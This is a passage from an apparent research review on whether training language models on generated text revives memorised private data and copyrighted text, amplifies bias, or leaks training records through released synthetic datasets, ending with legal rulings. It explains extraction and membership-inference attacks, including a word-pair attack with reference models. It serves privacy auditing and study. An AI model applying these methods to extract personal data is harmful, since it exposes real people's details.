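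| Model | Successful extractions before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 36 | 52 | 44% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41 | 53 | 29% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 48 | 58 | 21% |

Akkus and colleagues conclude that the generated emails revived the models' memory of real addresses. This is possible, but the counts are small. If the counts were independent, two of them would typically differ by 9 or 10 by chance alone, and the observed differences are 10 to 16. Because the researchers were looking for the worst case, they reported the best of four prompt templates for every model. For the fine-tuned models, they also chose the learning rate that gave the most extractions, which gave those models extra chances to score well.

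The researchers counted an extraction as successful if the answer scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to the real address. In their example, the real address is jdoe13@wellenergy.com and the fine-tuned model answers jdoe@wellenergy.com. A model could come that close by learning that the company's addresses use a first initial and surname. Each test prompt contained five other names with their addresses, so the model could pick up this pattern from the prompt. Luo and colleagues' warning about prompts that overlap with the answers may therefore apply here.

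The training text may also have contained some of the answers. Pythia 12B generated its emails from openings in the first 2,220 rows of the Enron dataset, and the tests used the first 1,000 rows of what appears to be the same dataset. Each opening omits the address tested in its row, but another email's header could easily include it. The roughly 2,000 generated emails contained over 60,000 pairs of names and addresses. They came from a larger model in the same family, so they were not strictly self-generated text, and they might have included addresses that the smaller models had never memorised.

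Two further tests make it less convincing that the model is recalling its original training data. Extractions also increased in a version of Meta's OPT that had not trained on Enron or any other email collection. They also increased in Pythia 1.4B when the researchers repeated the test with invented names and addresses in place of the real ones. Akkus and colleagues take these results to confirm that generated data increases privacy risk, with gains of about 40% for some templates. But a model cannot remember an invented address from its original training. In these tests it must have learned the general pattern, or picked up the addresses from the fine-tuning data or the prompt.

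A correct guess still reveals someone's address, so the practical risk remains even if the model is guessing. But how the model produced the address matters for the defence of self-generated text. If the address came from real emails in the prompts, the developer added it during data generation, and the defence doesn't apply. If the model learned a naming pattern, it became better at inferring private details that its weights may never have held.

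### A membership test with inconsistent figures

A second experiment by Akkus and colleagues used membership inference, which tests whether a document was in a model's training data. They fine-tuned Pythia 6.9B on legal questions and answers written by Llama 3 8B, then tested whether they could tell 100 court opinions in Pythia's training data apart from 100 similar ones outside it. The score is the probability that a test ranks a random training document above a random outside document, so guessing scores 0.5.

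Four such tests scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on the original model and between 0.73 and 0.87 on the fine-tuned one, with the best settings for each test. The paper describes the increase as over 40% in some places and as 20% or nearly 20% in others. The figures in its results table imply relative increases of 43% to 86%.

The fine-tuned model received each court opinion inside an instruction template, while the original model received the plain text. This difference is a bigger problem for the comparison than the percentages. The reported increases in membership test results were large at every setting, including the lowest learning rate, where the model's accuracy on legal questions hardly changed. If training at that rate had little effect on the model, the template may account for part of the increase. Testing both models in both formats would show whether it does. Even an increase caused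 by the training would not mean that Pythia had become more likely to write out the court opinions, because a membership test only scores documents that someone already has.

### Addresses that return after later training

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that later training can revive a particular person's details. In their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each exactly once. At regular intervals, they prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

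The model did not produce some addresses soon after training on them, but did so later, once it had trained on other people's details. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they observed. The model also produced some addresses, stopped for a time and then produced them again. Duan and colleagues had recovered seemingly forgotten passages by adding random numbers to the weights, and ordinary training had a similar effect in Borkar and colleagues' study.

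The later text affected whether addresses became extractable. When the researchers repeated the training for four of these addresses with different later data, the addresses became extractable in only about 36% of trials. In another test, they removed all later text that overlapped with the names in 177 affected addresses, and only 10 could still be extracted. Training on the address of one person named John, for example, can apparently help a model recall the address of another John.

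This suggests that training on self-generated text could expose someone's details even if the text doesn't contain them. A developer might search the text for known private addresses, find none, and train on it. The common names and address formats in the text could still make a stored address easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues used real addresses in human-written text, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be with a model's own samples.

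It is also compatible with the large fall in memorisation that Alemohammad and colleagues found. They reported totals, which can fall by 94% even if a few passages that the model previously failed to complete become extractable. Those passages matter more to the people concerned than the total does.

### Novels that bring back other novels

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make the largest claims about revived memorisation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and generated 100 versions of each passage. Their main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that appear in any version as part of a matching run of at least five words.

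Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage across 81 books was 7.4%. After training on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% coverage on books by other authors. Some matches were too long to be coincidences, and the longest exceeded 460 words. Training on other randomly chosen authors gave similar results.

In two further tests, training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels produced about as much copying as training on Murakami's, while training on 5,736 short stories written by a GPT model produced much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes stored text easier to draw out only when the fine-tuning text overlaps with the original training data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly do.

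The two tests are too narrow to show that machine-written text in general has little effect, which would be reassuring for synthetic data. The researchers ran both on one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and the stories were not the tested models' own output. They came from the SimpleStories collection and probably differed from Woolf's novels in style as well as in authorship. Training on literary prose may teach a model to write more like a novelist, which would by itself produce more short matches with a novel.

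Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorisation. They count matches as short as five words, far below the usual threshold of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contain detailed summaries that give the names, the events and some of the wording in order. The figures exclude any five-word sequence that appears in the prompt, but a model can still assemble a matching phrase from words scattered through the summary.

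Cooper also disputes that the synthetic stories had almost no effect. Training on them raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%. Cooper points out that a figure this size can't count as close to zero in a control test and as substantial memorisation in the main experiment. But GPT-4o's longest match stayed at 18 words, so the extra coverage may consist mostly of chance phrases and words from the summaries. After training on the same stories, Gemini and DeepSeek produced matches of 64 and 90 words, which are long enough to count as extraction. Liu and colleagues give full results from before fine-tuning only for GPT-4o, so it is hard to tell how much of this copying the stories caused.

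A later version of the study reports the lengths of the matches, which help separate the strong results from the weak ones. In the tests on other authors' books, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so roughly 3% of a book's words were in matches long enough to meet Cooper's standard. But some books were far above that average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of more than 50 words.

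The researchers also measured chance matches by comparing each book with text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, so chance explains some of the 48.5% but not most of it. This check doesn't address Cooper's concern about leakage, because the prompts summarised a different book. A better check would apply the whole procedure to novels published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its passage and the length of the longest match. That makes leakage an unlikely source of the long matches, but it is weak evidence about the short ones.

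Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. In earlier research, fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service led it to reproduce parts of *New York Times* articles. The disagreement is about how much of the copying in the new study is real, and the long matches show that some of it is.

### Does resemblance to the original training data matter?

To support their explanation, Liu and colleagues cite *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026), a study of replay, the practice of mixing text like the original training data into fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang found that adding general web text improved small models' performance on a different target task, such as mathematics or following instructions. In the best case, the models learned as much as they would have from 1.87 times as much target data. Replay also raised an 8-billion-parameter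 Llama model's accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by 2%.

Kotha and Liang measured how well models learned the new task, not whether they recalled old passages. Replay helped most when the models had seen little of the target material before, and it stopped helping when most of that material was already in the original training data. Their results therefore offer at most indirect support for the idea that training on familiar text makes memorised text easier to draw out.

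Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 405B are more relevant, because Meta released both the base model and the post-trained version. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with matches of up to 2,680 words. Post-training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Cooper's objections apply to these percentages too. Still, the size of the increase suggests that post-training had left much of the text in the weights and that a modest amount of further training made it accessible again.

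Training an assistant on its own text could make stored content either easier or harder to draw out. Its ordinary answers resemble its post-training data, so training on them might help to keep memorised text suppressed. Text sampled from a start token alone is closer to the original training data. If Liu and colleagues are right about resemblance, training on such text could undo part of the assistant's post-training, even at a temperature of 1. The zero-gradient result predicts no such change on average if the assistant itself wrote the text, but it doesn't apply if the developer samples the text from the base model. The two models have different weights and so assign different probabilities to the text, and training on it moves the assistant back towards the base model's output.

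## Does bias grow when models are trained on model output again and again?

Developers often train a model partly on text from an earlier model, then use the new model's text to help train the next. They can do this deliberately, or it can happen when they collect model-written text that people have posted on the web. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares this process to the way human culture passes from one generation of learners to the next. Training a model on its own unaltered samples changes nothing on average, but any chance deviation in one round becomes the starting point for the next.

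### How a 60/40 association changes

Suppose that a model writing about a nurse uses "she" 60% of the time and "he" 40% of the time. It writes 100 such texts at a temperature of 1, and its successor learns the proportion in those texts exactly. The expected share of "she" is still 60%, but the actual share will typically be about 5 points too high or too low. If it comes out at 64%, the next round starts from 64%, and nothing pulls it back. After $k$ rounds of $M$ texts each, the typical deviation is

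$$\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)^{k}\right)}.$$

This comes to 15 points after ten rounds with 100 texts per round, but only 1.5 points with 10,000. If the loop runs long enough, one pronoun disappears. There is a 60% chance that "she" survives and a 40% chance that "he" does.

Low-temperature sampling pushes the share in one direction. If the model chooses the pronoun as a single token, a temperature of $t$ changes the share from $p$ to $p'$ according to

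$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/t}.$$

At a temperature of 0.7, the share of "she" rises from 60% to 64%, 70%, 77%, 84% and 92% over five rounds. Generating more texts doesn't prevent this, because the change isn't due to chance. Greedy decoding would raise the share to 100% in one round, while a temperature of 1.25 would bring it closer to an even split, at 53% after five rounds.

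### Rare content disappears first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general decline called model collapse. Models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare content, and later models may produce data that looks little like the original. Something with a probability below one in $M$ will appear less than once on average in $M$ samples. If it doesn't appear at all, a model trained only on those samples can't pass it on.

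The researchers tested this on OPT-125M, using Wikipedia text. Each model read 64-token blocks from the original articles and wrote the next 64 tokens, and the next model trained on that output. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one, so the experiment combined random drift with a steady push towards likely text.

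The loss of rare content could reduce privacy risks for most people while increasing them for a few and leaving stereotypes in place. In the earlier example of 1,000 people's private details, a dataset of a million samples contained about 95 people's. If each successor model learns perfectly from a dataset of that size, the tenth dataset contains only about 17 people's details, but each person's appear about six times.

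A common stereotype will not disappear this way, and low-temperature sampling strengthens it, but its counterexamples may be rare enough to vanish. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups. A developer who tracked only private details could therefore see an improvement while stereotyping got worse. The experiments below measured bias over several rounds but did not track private details, so the prediction about privacy remains untested.

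### Experiments with images

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that label photographs and then train on a growing mix of human and model labels. They also proved a limit on how far bias can grow. Suppose each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most $\delta$, and each round adds $m$ human-labelled and $k$ model-labelled examples. If the training data eventually settles at an excess bias of $B$, only the model-labelled part contributes to it:

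$$B=\frac{k}{m+k}(B+\delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad B+\delta=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The model's own excess bias is $B+\delta$. It can reach twice $\delta$ if half of the new labels come from people, and five times $\delta$ if only a fifth do.

In one test, the photographs showed activities such as cooking, for which 70% of the human labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. With $\delta$ at about 20 points, the limit is 110% even when only half of the labels come from the model, so it rules nothing out. After 16 rounds, the share of "female" predictions was 95% when half of the new labels came from the model and 97% when four fifths did. For activities that people mostly labelled male, the share of "male" predictions rose. Most of the exaggeration was already present in the first model, which had trained only on human labels.

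The same loop barely affected a simpler classifier. Taori and Hashimoto gave it images, half of which showed dogs, and after 90 rounds the share it labelled as dogs had risen by less than one percentage point. This classifier reproduced the proportions in its training data well, so little exaggeration built up.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained successive image generators and classifiers. With celebrity photographs, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated images. But with coloured digits, the balance between the groups hardly changed, even as the images converged on something like an 8. A dataset of faces of different races also kept its group balance, though the images deteriorated badly.

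A developer could miss this problem by comparing each classifier only with its predecessor. On the coloured digits, accuracy measured against the original data fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds. But each classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair when compared with its predecessor, because it had learned to repeat its predecessor's mistakes.

### Experiments with language models

Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2 on half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and toxicity did not grow. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on a growing set of sentence endings, and the model generated 80% of the new ones. After 13 rounds of sampling from only the more likely tokens, 14.5% of the model's endings were toxic, the same as at the start. With beam search, the figure fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. Taori and Hashimoto write in their introduction that toxicity amplifies, but these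 results don't show an increase.

This fits the 60/40 example, since most endings were not toxic and beam search favours what is most likely. Quotation marks did become more common under beam search, rising from an average of 2.5 per ending to 5.7. With sampling, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied political slant by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote each article from short stretches of the original, using deterministic decoding, and they repeated the process for ten rounds. After the training on human text, a classifier rated 53.7% of the articles as right-leaning. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off.

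The direction of this change probably depends on GPT-2, which produced few left-leaning articles even before fine-tuning. The later percentages are also hard to interpret, because the text was largely incoherent by the tenth round. Even an early example raises doubts about the classifier, which gave a 99.6% probability of being centrist to an article about immigration that Wang and colleagues considered more right-leaning than the original.

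In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a better-controlled test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more recent small model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on its own biographies. The model wrote these either by continuing the first 30 tokens of real biographies or by writing whole biographies after seeing three real examples. They also compared training the same model continuously with restarting from an earlier version each round.

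In the bias test, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The table shows the typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women, in percentage points.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
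| Whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, with restarts | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, with restarts | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

All 20 results from model-written text show more bias than every later result from human text. This is good evidence that the model's own text, and not repeated training alone, increased the bias. The evidence that bias keeps growing is weaker, because much of the increase came in the first round. After that, the gap widened in some versions, stayed about level in one and narrowed in another.

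The gap between men and women may have narrowed because the model was getting worse overall rather than less biased. By the fifth round, the continuously trained model that wrote whole biographies scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about what guessing would give.

Results for single professions can show large but unstable changes. With continued openings and no restarts, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points. For fashion and art models, the advantage switched from 21 points for women in the fourth round to 24 points for men in the fifth. Two other bias tests disagreed about the same version. One score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype rose from 57.8% to 61.3% and then fell to 55.6%.

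Larger models may behave differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined how gender and cultural bias in model-written training data affected ten tasks, mainly with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. It describes the results as complex and says more research is needed.

### Mixing in human text

Human text limits the growth of bias, but a small amount may not limit it much. In the nurse example at a temperature of 0.7, the share of "she" settles at about 94% if 10% of each round's training data is human text with the original 60/40 split, and at about 66% if half of the data is.

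Keeping a small share of the original text seems to be enough to prevent model collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in every round, OPT-125M's performance declined only slightly. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, keeping 10% of the human articles also preserved the quality of the text, and the right-leaning share fell from 53.7% at the start to 41.9% after ten rounds. It fell to 42.7% when they kept all the earlier training data, both human and model-written. The share probably fell because the balanced human articles kept correcting the model's slant.

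The first version of *Bias Amplification* concluded that both methods work against bias as well as collapse. A later version qualifies this after a second experiment, in which all the human articles were centrist. Keeping 10% of them prevented collapse, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that bias can grow even when collapse is under control. But a model that learned perfectly from those articles would write only centrist ones, so the human text itself was pushing the share up. The published version adds simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, as it does in the low-temperature example.

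Proskurina and colleagues' results also suggest that including human text offers limited protection. When the model continued openings written by people, nearly half of the resulting training text was human-written, but the gap between men and women still grew.

Even a little synthetic text can measurably change a model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Flaws*, trained a model on 300 billion tokens, 2% of them questions and answers written by GPT-4. The model's average benchmark score rose from 25.5 to 32.7, but it became worse at following instructions after later chat training. Training on another 300 billion tokens of human text only partly reversed the decline. The researchers did not measure social bias, and the training took place in a single round.

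### Curating the output

Selection can have a much larger effect over several rounds of training than over one. Suppose a developer's filter is four times as likely to keep one kind of content as any other, and the model learns the resulting proportions exactly. Content that starts at 0.2% would then reach about 67% after five rounds. If the filter instead removed 90% of that content each round, its share would fall to about two texts in 100 million.

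Developers can also use selection to correct an imbalance. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes research showing that a generator with suitable constraints can produce fair synthetic data from unfair real data. Wyllie and colleagues tried a simpler approach with images, drawing 25% to 33% more samples than each training batch needed and selecting from them to balance the groups and labels as evenly as possible.

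Applying this to a series of classifiers made the results fairer on three of the four image collections. It did not help on the collection of faces of different races, because the generator produced too few usable faces from most of the groups, and selecting among a model's samples can't restore people the model no longer generates.

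## What does a released synthetic dataset reveal about the private data behind it?

A hospital that can't share its patients' letters might fine-tune a language model on them, have the model write new letters and publish only those. Outsiders could study the synthetic letters but would have no access to the model. Any patient details in the letters would therefore be newly exposed to them, even though the model's weights already encoded those details. The privacy risk depends on how much a reader can learn from the text alone.

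A reader might find a private detail in the synthetic text, or might only work out that a certain person's record was in the training data. Even that can be harmful. If the training data were letters from an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's letter was among them would reveal a diagnosis.

### Planting records and trying to detect them

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested whether membership inference works on synthetic text without access to the model that generated it. They used canaries, artificial records that researchers add to training data to see whether anyone can detect them later. They made 1,000 canaries for each test and included each with probability one half. An attacker who can tell which canaries were included has learned something about the training data.

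The researchers used three public collections in place of private data: 43,296 excerpts from film reviews (SST-2), 120,000 news articles (AG News) and 100,000 sentence pairs from a test of logical inference (SNLI). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each collection with short prompts, such as one asking for a news article about sport, then used the same prompts to generate as many synthetic records as there were real ones. The synthetic reviews were almost as useful as the real ones for training a program to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with 91.5% accuracy compared with 92.3%.

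The attacker starts by counting which words follow which in the published text. The estimated probability that word $w_j$ follows word $w_{j-1}$ is

$$P(w_j \mid w_{j-1}) = \frac{C(w_{j-1}, w_j) + 1}{C(w_{j-1}) + V},$$

where $C$ is the number of times a word or pair appears and $V$ is the number of different words. Adding 1 prevents an unseen pair from getting a probability of zero. Multiplying these probabilities along a canary gives the probability of the whole canary.

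Suppose the published text uses 20,000 different words and contains "crimson" 40 times, three of them right before "ledger". If we add one to the count of every possible word pair, the estimated probability that "ledger" follows "crimson" is 4 in 20,040. If the pair never appeared, the probability would be 1 in 20,040, a quarter as high. A 50-word canary has 49 such pairs, so small differences can add up.

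Some canaries score highly just because they consist of common words. To correct for this, the attacker trains four reference models on the same private data, two with the canary and two without it, and generates text from each. The final score is the canary's probability in the published text divided by its average probability in the four reference texts.

The table gives the attack's scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. Each included canary appeared 12 times in the training data. The ordinary canaries were real records from the same collection, and a language model wrote the unusual ones to be hard to predict.

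| Collection | Canaries | Attacker has the model | Attacker has only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Film reviews | Unusual | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| News articles | Ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| News articles | Unusual | 0.996 | 0.654 |
| Sentence pairs | Ordinary | 0.892 | 0.718 |
| Sentence pairs | Unusual | 0.998 | 0.534 |

The text alone gave the attacker real information, though much less than the model did. Meeus and colleagues' highest score for text alone, 0.77 for sentence pairs, came from canaries that had their own category label. The generation prompts also used that label, which in effect asked the model for text like the canaries. A real publisher would have no reason to do this.

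With false alarms limited to 1%, an attacker who had only the synthetic text identified 5% of the ordinary canaries in the news articles, while an attacker with access to the model identified 94%. For film reviews, the figures were 10% and 15%.

These scores are for a worst case, since few attackers could train reference models on the private data and few real records appear 12 times. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model. However, the word-pair attack improved when the researchers generated more synthetic text, up to eight times the size of the original collection, so a publisher who keeps releasing new text from the same model adds to the risk. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record, reduced the text-only scores to about 0.5.

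### Why an unusual record leaves less trace

An attacker with access to the model can measure a canary's probability directly. This works best for canaries with high perplexity, because a model that assigns high probability to such an unusual sequence has almost certainly been trained on it. This attacker's scores rose steadily with canary perplexity. Scores for an attacker with only the synthetic text rose at first and then fell, approaching 0.5 for canaries that were close to random words.

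A model can learn a strange sequence without ever writing it. If prompted for a film review, it will begin like a film review, and nothing in that opening makes a string of random words likely to follow.

Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. A model might generate the opening on its own, which would make the learned ending more likely to influence what comes next. In the film reviews, canaries with 30 ordinary words out of 50 scored 0.760, compared with 0.673 for wholly unusual canaries and 0.741 for wholly ordinary ones. In the news articles, the best mixed canaries scored 0.716, wholly unusual ones 0.692, and wholly ordinary ones 0.676.

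Only the first of these gains is clearly larger than chance, because with about 500 canaries on each side, a score near 0.7 is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction. News canaries with a short ordinary opening also scored lower than those with none. But if the explanation is right, medical letters and bank forms are at greater risk, since they often begin with standard wording and end with something specific to one person.

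The traces were too faint for a reader to notice. When the model had trained on a mixed canary in the film reviews, an average of 29.6 of the canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text, compared with 28.0 when it had not. Eight-word sequences from the canaries almost never appeared in either case, so a publisher who searched for copied sentences would have found nothing wrong.

### Matches that would have happened anyway

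Searching for private details has the opposite problem, because it can find matches that have nothing to do with the training data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that measures how often this happens. The audit randomly assigns each private record to a training set or a held-out set of about the same size. It generates synthetic data from the training set alone, then searches that data for names, phone numbers, account numbers and other details that belong to only one person in the two sets combined. A match with a held-out record is called a phantom disclosure, since the generator never received that record.

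They tested three ways of making synthetic data. In the first, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the training records and used it to generate 100,000 new ones. In the second, they added differential privacy to the fine-tuning, and the audit found no significant excess of matches with training records. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each training record, with instructions to leave out personal information and avoid copying sentences. The table shows some of the results for rewriting and for fine-tuning without differential privacy.

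| Private data | Method | Matches with training records | Matches with held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | Fine-tuning | 492 | 271 |
| User profiles | Fine-tuning | 356 | 230 |
| Online posts | Fine-tuning | 39 | 16 |
| Financial documents | Rewriting | 17 | 14 |
| Online posts | Rewriting | 37 | 2 |
| Job postings | Rewriting | 116 | 5 |

For the fine-tuned model and the financial documents, Amin and colleagues count 271 of the 763 matches, over 35%, as phantoms because they match held-out records. That share understates the problem, because the training and held-out sets are about the same size, so roughly 271 of the 492 training matches would probably have occurred without training on those records. Training therefore explains only about 221 matches. An auditor who compared the synthetic data only with the training records would have found 492 apparent leaks, more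 than twice that number.

Before looking at the synthetic data, an attacker would give a person a 50% chance of being in the training set. A match raises this to about 64% for the fine-tuned model's financial documents and to 96% for the rewritten job postings. Rewriting produced far fewer matches for the financial documents, but nearly all of its matches in the job postings were real leaks.

The financial documents, profiles and posts describe fictitious people, so the counts don't show how many real people such a release would expose. The paper also counts copied strings of 11 to 20 words, but two of its results for the fine-tuned model can't be right. For the financial documents, 58% of these matches came from training records, yet the paper gives 83% as a lower bound on that share.

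Other audits don't include such a comparison in their measure. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) counts how many typical synthetic records lie close to a real one. A high count could mean that the generator copied real records, or just that it learned what the population looks like.

Amin and colleagues suggest three reasons for phantoms. A model may learn a general pattern from the training records, such as a common area code. It may have learned the format of a phone number before fine-tuning. Or the original model may have been trained on web pages that contained the held-out person's details. In the last case, the model memorised a real detail from the web, not from the hospital's private letters, but the hospital's synthetic letters would still expose the person.

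### What rewriting leaves in

A model can rewrite a record without having memorised it, because the record is in the prompt. Its output can keep the record's meaning without any of the wording. Amin and colleagues measured how close in meaning the most distinctive comments in a collection of *New York Times* reader comments were to their nearest synthetic comments. This measure distinguished training comments from held-out ones with a score of 0.93. One comment was about Colombian football clubs once owned by drug traffickers, and the nearest synthetic comment made the same argument about the same clubs in different words. A colleague who had heard the commenter make that argument might recognise it.

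The instructions for rewriting private records make a large difference to what the synthetic version reveals. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, started with 5,000 computer-generated patient records and added canaries, which are records planted to test for leaks, for 100 more invented patients. Each canary listed a drug with a made-up name, such as Mabsartinib. Several language models then rewrote the records under one of two instructions. The first was to paraphrase the record and preserve every medical fact. The second was to replace anything rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible invention and leave common medical information unchanged.

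In the paper's example, the plain paraphrase kept the patient's name, date of birth, address and made-up drug. The paraphrase produced with the second instruction replaced all four but kept the high blood pressure and tooth decay.

To measure leakage, Zhao and colleagues trained a second model on the rewritten records and tested how easily it could predict the made-up drug name. The second instruction reduced leakage for every rewriting model they compared. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the drug name remained hard to predict even when a canary appeared 64 times. A program that only removed names, addresses and similar identifiers did poorly because it left the drug names in place.

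Training a second model is an indirect way to measure what a published dataset reveals, since anyone reading the plain paraphrases could see the patient's name and drug. The made-up drug names may also be unusually easy for a rewriting model to detect. Because it processes one record at a time, it can detect a strange word but may not detect that only one patient in the collection has a certain combination of common illnesses. Checking the text before release is still useful. When another language model compared the originals with their rewrites and scored them for privacy, its ranking of the rewritten datasets closely matched the measured leakage (a correlation of 0.89).

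### Invented details and real people

A model can write a convincing address that belongs to nobody by combining a common street name, a house number and a town. The street may not exist in that town, or may have no house with that number.

Invented details, such as phone numbers, can match real people by chance. An American area code has about eight million possible numbers. Suppose half of them are in use, 8,000 belong to a bank's customers, and a model writes 10,000 numbers at random. About 5,000 of the model's numbers will belong to real people, but only about ten will belong to the bank's customers, whether or not the model trained on their records.

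Those strangers can come to harm even though the bank has leaked nothing about them. They may get unwanted calls, or find their number next to someone else's debts. Replacing private details with plausible ones can create the same problem. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the rewritten text gives the patient an ordinary name, an address in a real Massachusetts city and a prescription for imatinib, a drug for leukaemia and some other cancers. If someone with that name lives there, a reader could conclude that they have cancer.

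A reader without a held-out set can't tell which details are real. This gives some protection to a patient whose real details appear, who can plausibly say the model made them up, but it makes things worse for someone the model has accidentally linked to a false diagnosis. Labelling the dataset as synthetic helps only if people keep the label when they copy from it. Amin and colleagues warn that data that only appears to leak private information can cause problems too, though neither they nor Zhao and colleagues describe an actual case.

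### Whether the law treats stored content as data or as a copy

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the regulators who enforce the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. The opinion concludes that such data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that national regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

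A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting a person's data from it or of obtaining that data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The legal status of stored content therefore depends on how accessible it is. The test applies to each person separately, so a model that readily reveals one patient's details would fail even if everyone else's were safe.

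The opinion is about models, but two of its points matter for published text. The EDPB includes membership inference among the risks regulators should consider, so traces like those Meeus and colleagues detected could count against a claim of anonymity. It also accepts that personal data can be inaccurate, for example when a model inferred it statistically. A false diagnosis linked to an identifiable person may therefore fall under the GDPR.

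Copyright law raises a similar question about lyrics and books. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. In a passage quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that it did not need to settle how memorisation works. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court treated storing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user as separate acts of reproduction. According to the law firm CMS, the court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs and rejected the argument that only users were responsible. On this reasoning, a developer can't excuse a copied lyric in a synthetic dataset by saying the model already contained it, because the stored copy is itself an infringement.

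The ruling in GEMA v. OpenAI isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described it as still under appeal in August 2026. That second article covers another case, in which the same regional court ruled on July 31, 2026 that the music generator Suno had infringed GEMA's rights. That judgment was not yet final either. RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA, says the court found reproduction both in the model and in its outputs.

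Courts elsewhere have not followed the Munich court. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the English judgment on Stable Diffusion. Taylor Wessing notes that the US court in *Kadrey*, a case authors brought against Meta, did not analyse whether weights are copies. It considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for the authors' books, and found little proof that the model reproduced them.

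## Can planted content or hidden traits pass to another model through generated text?

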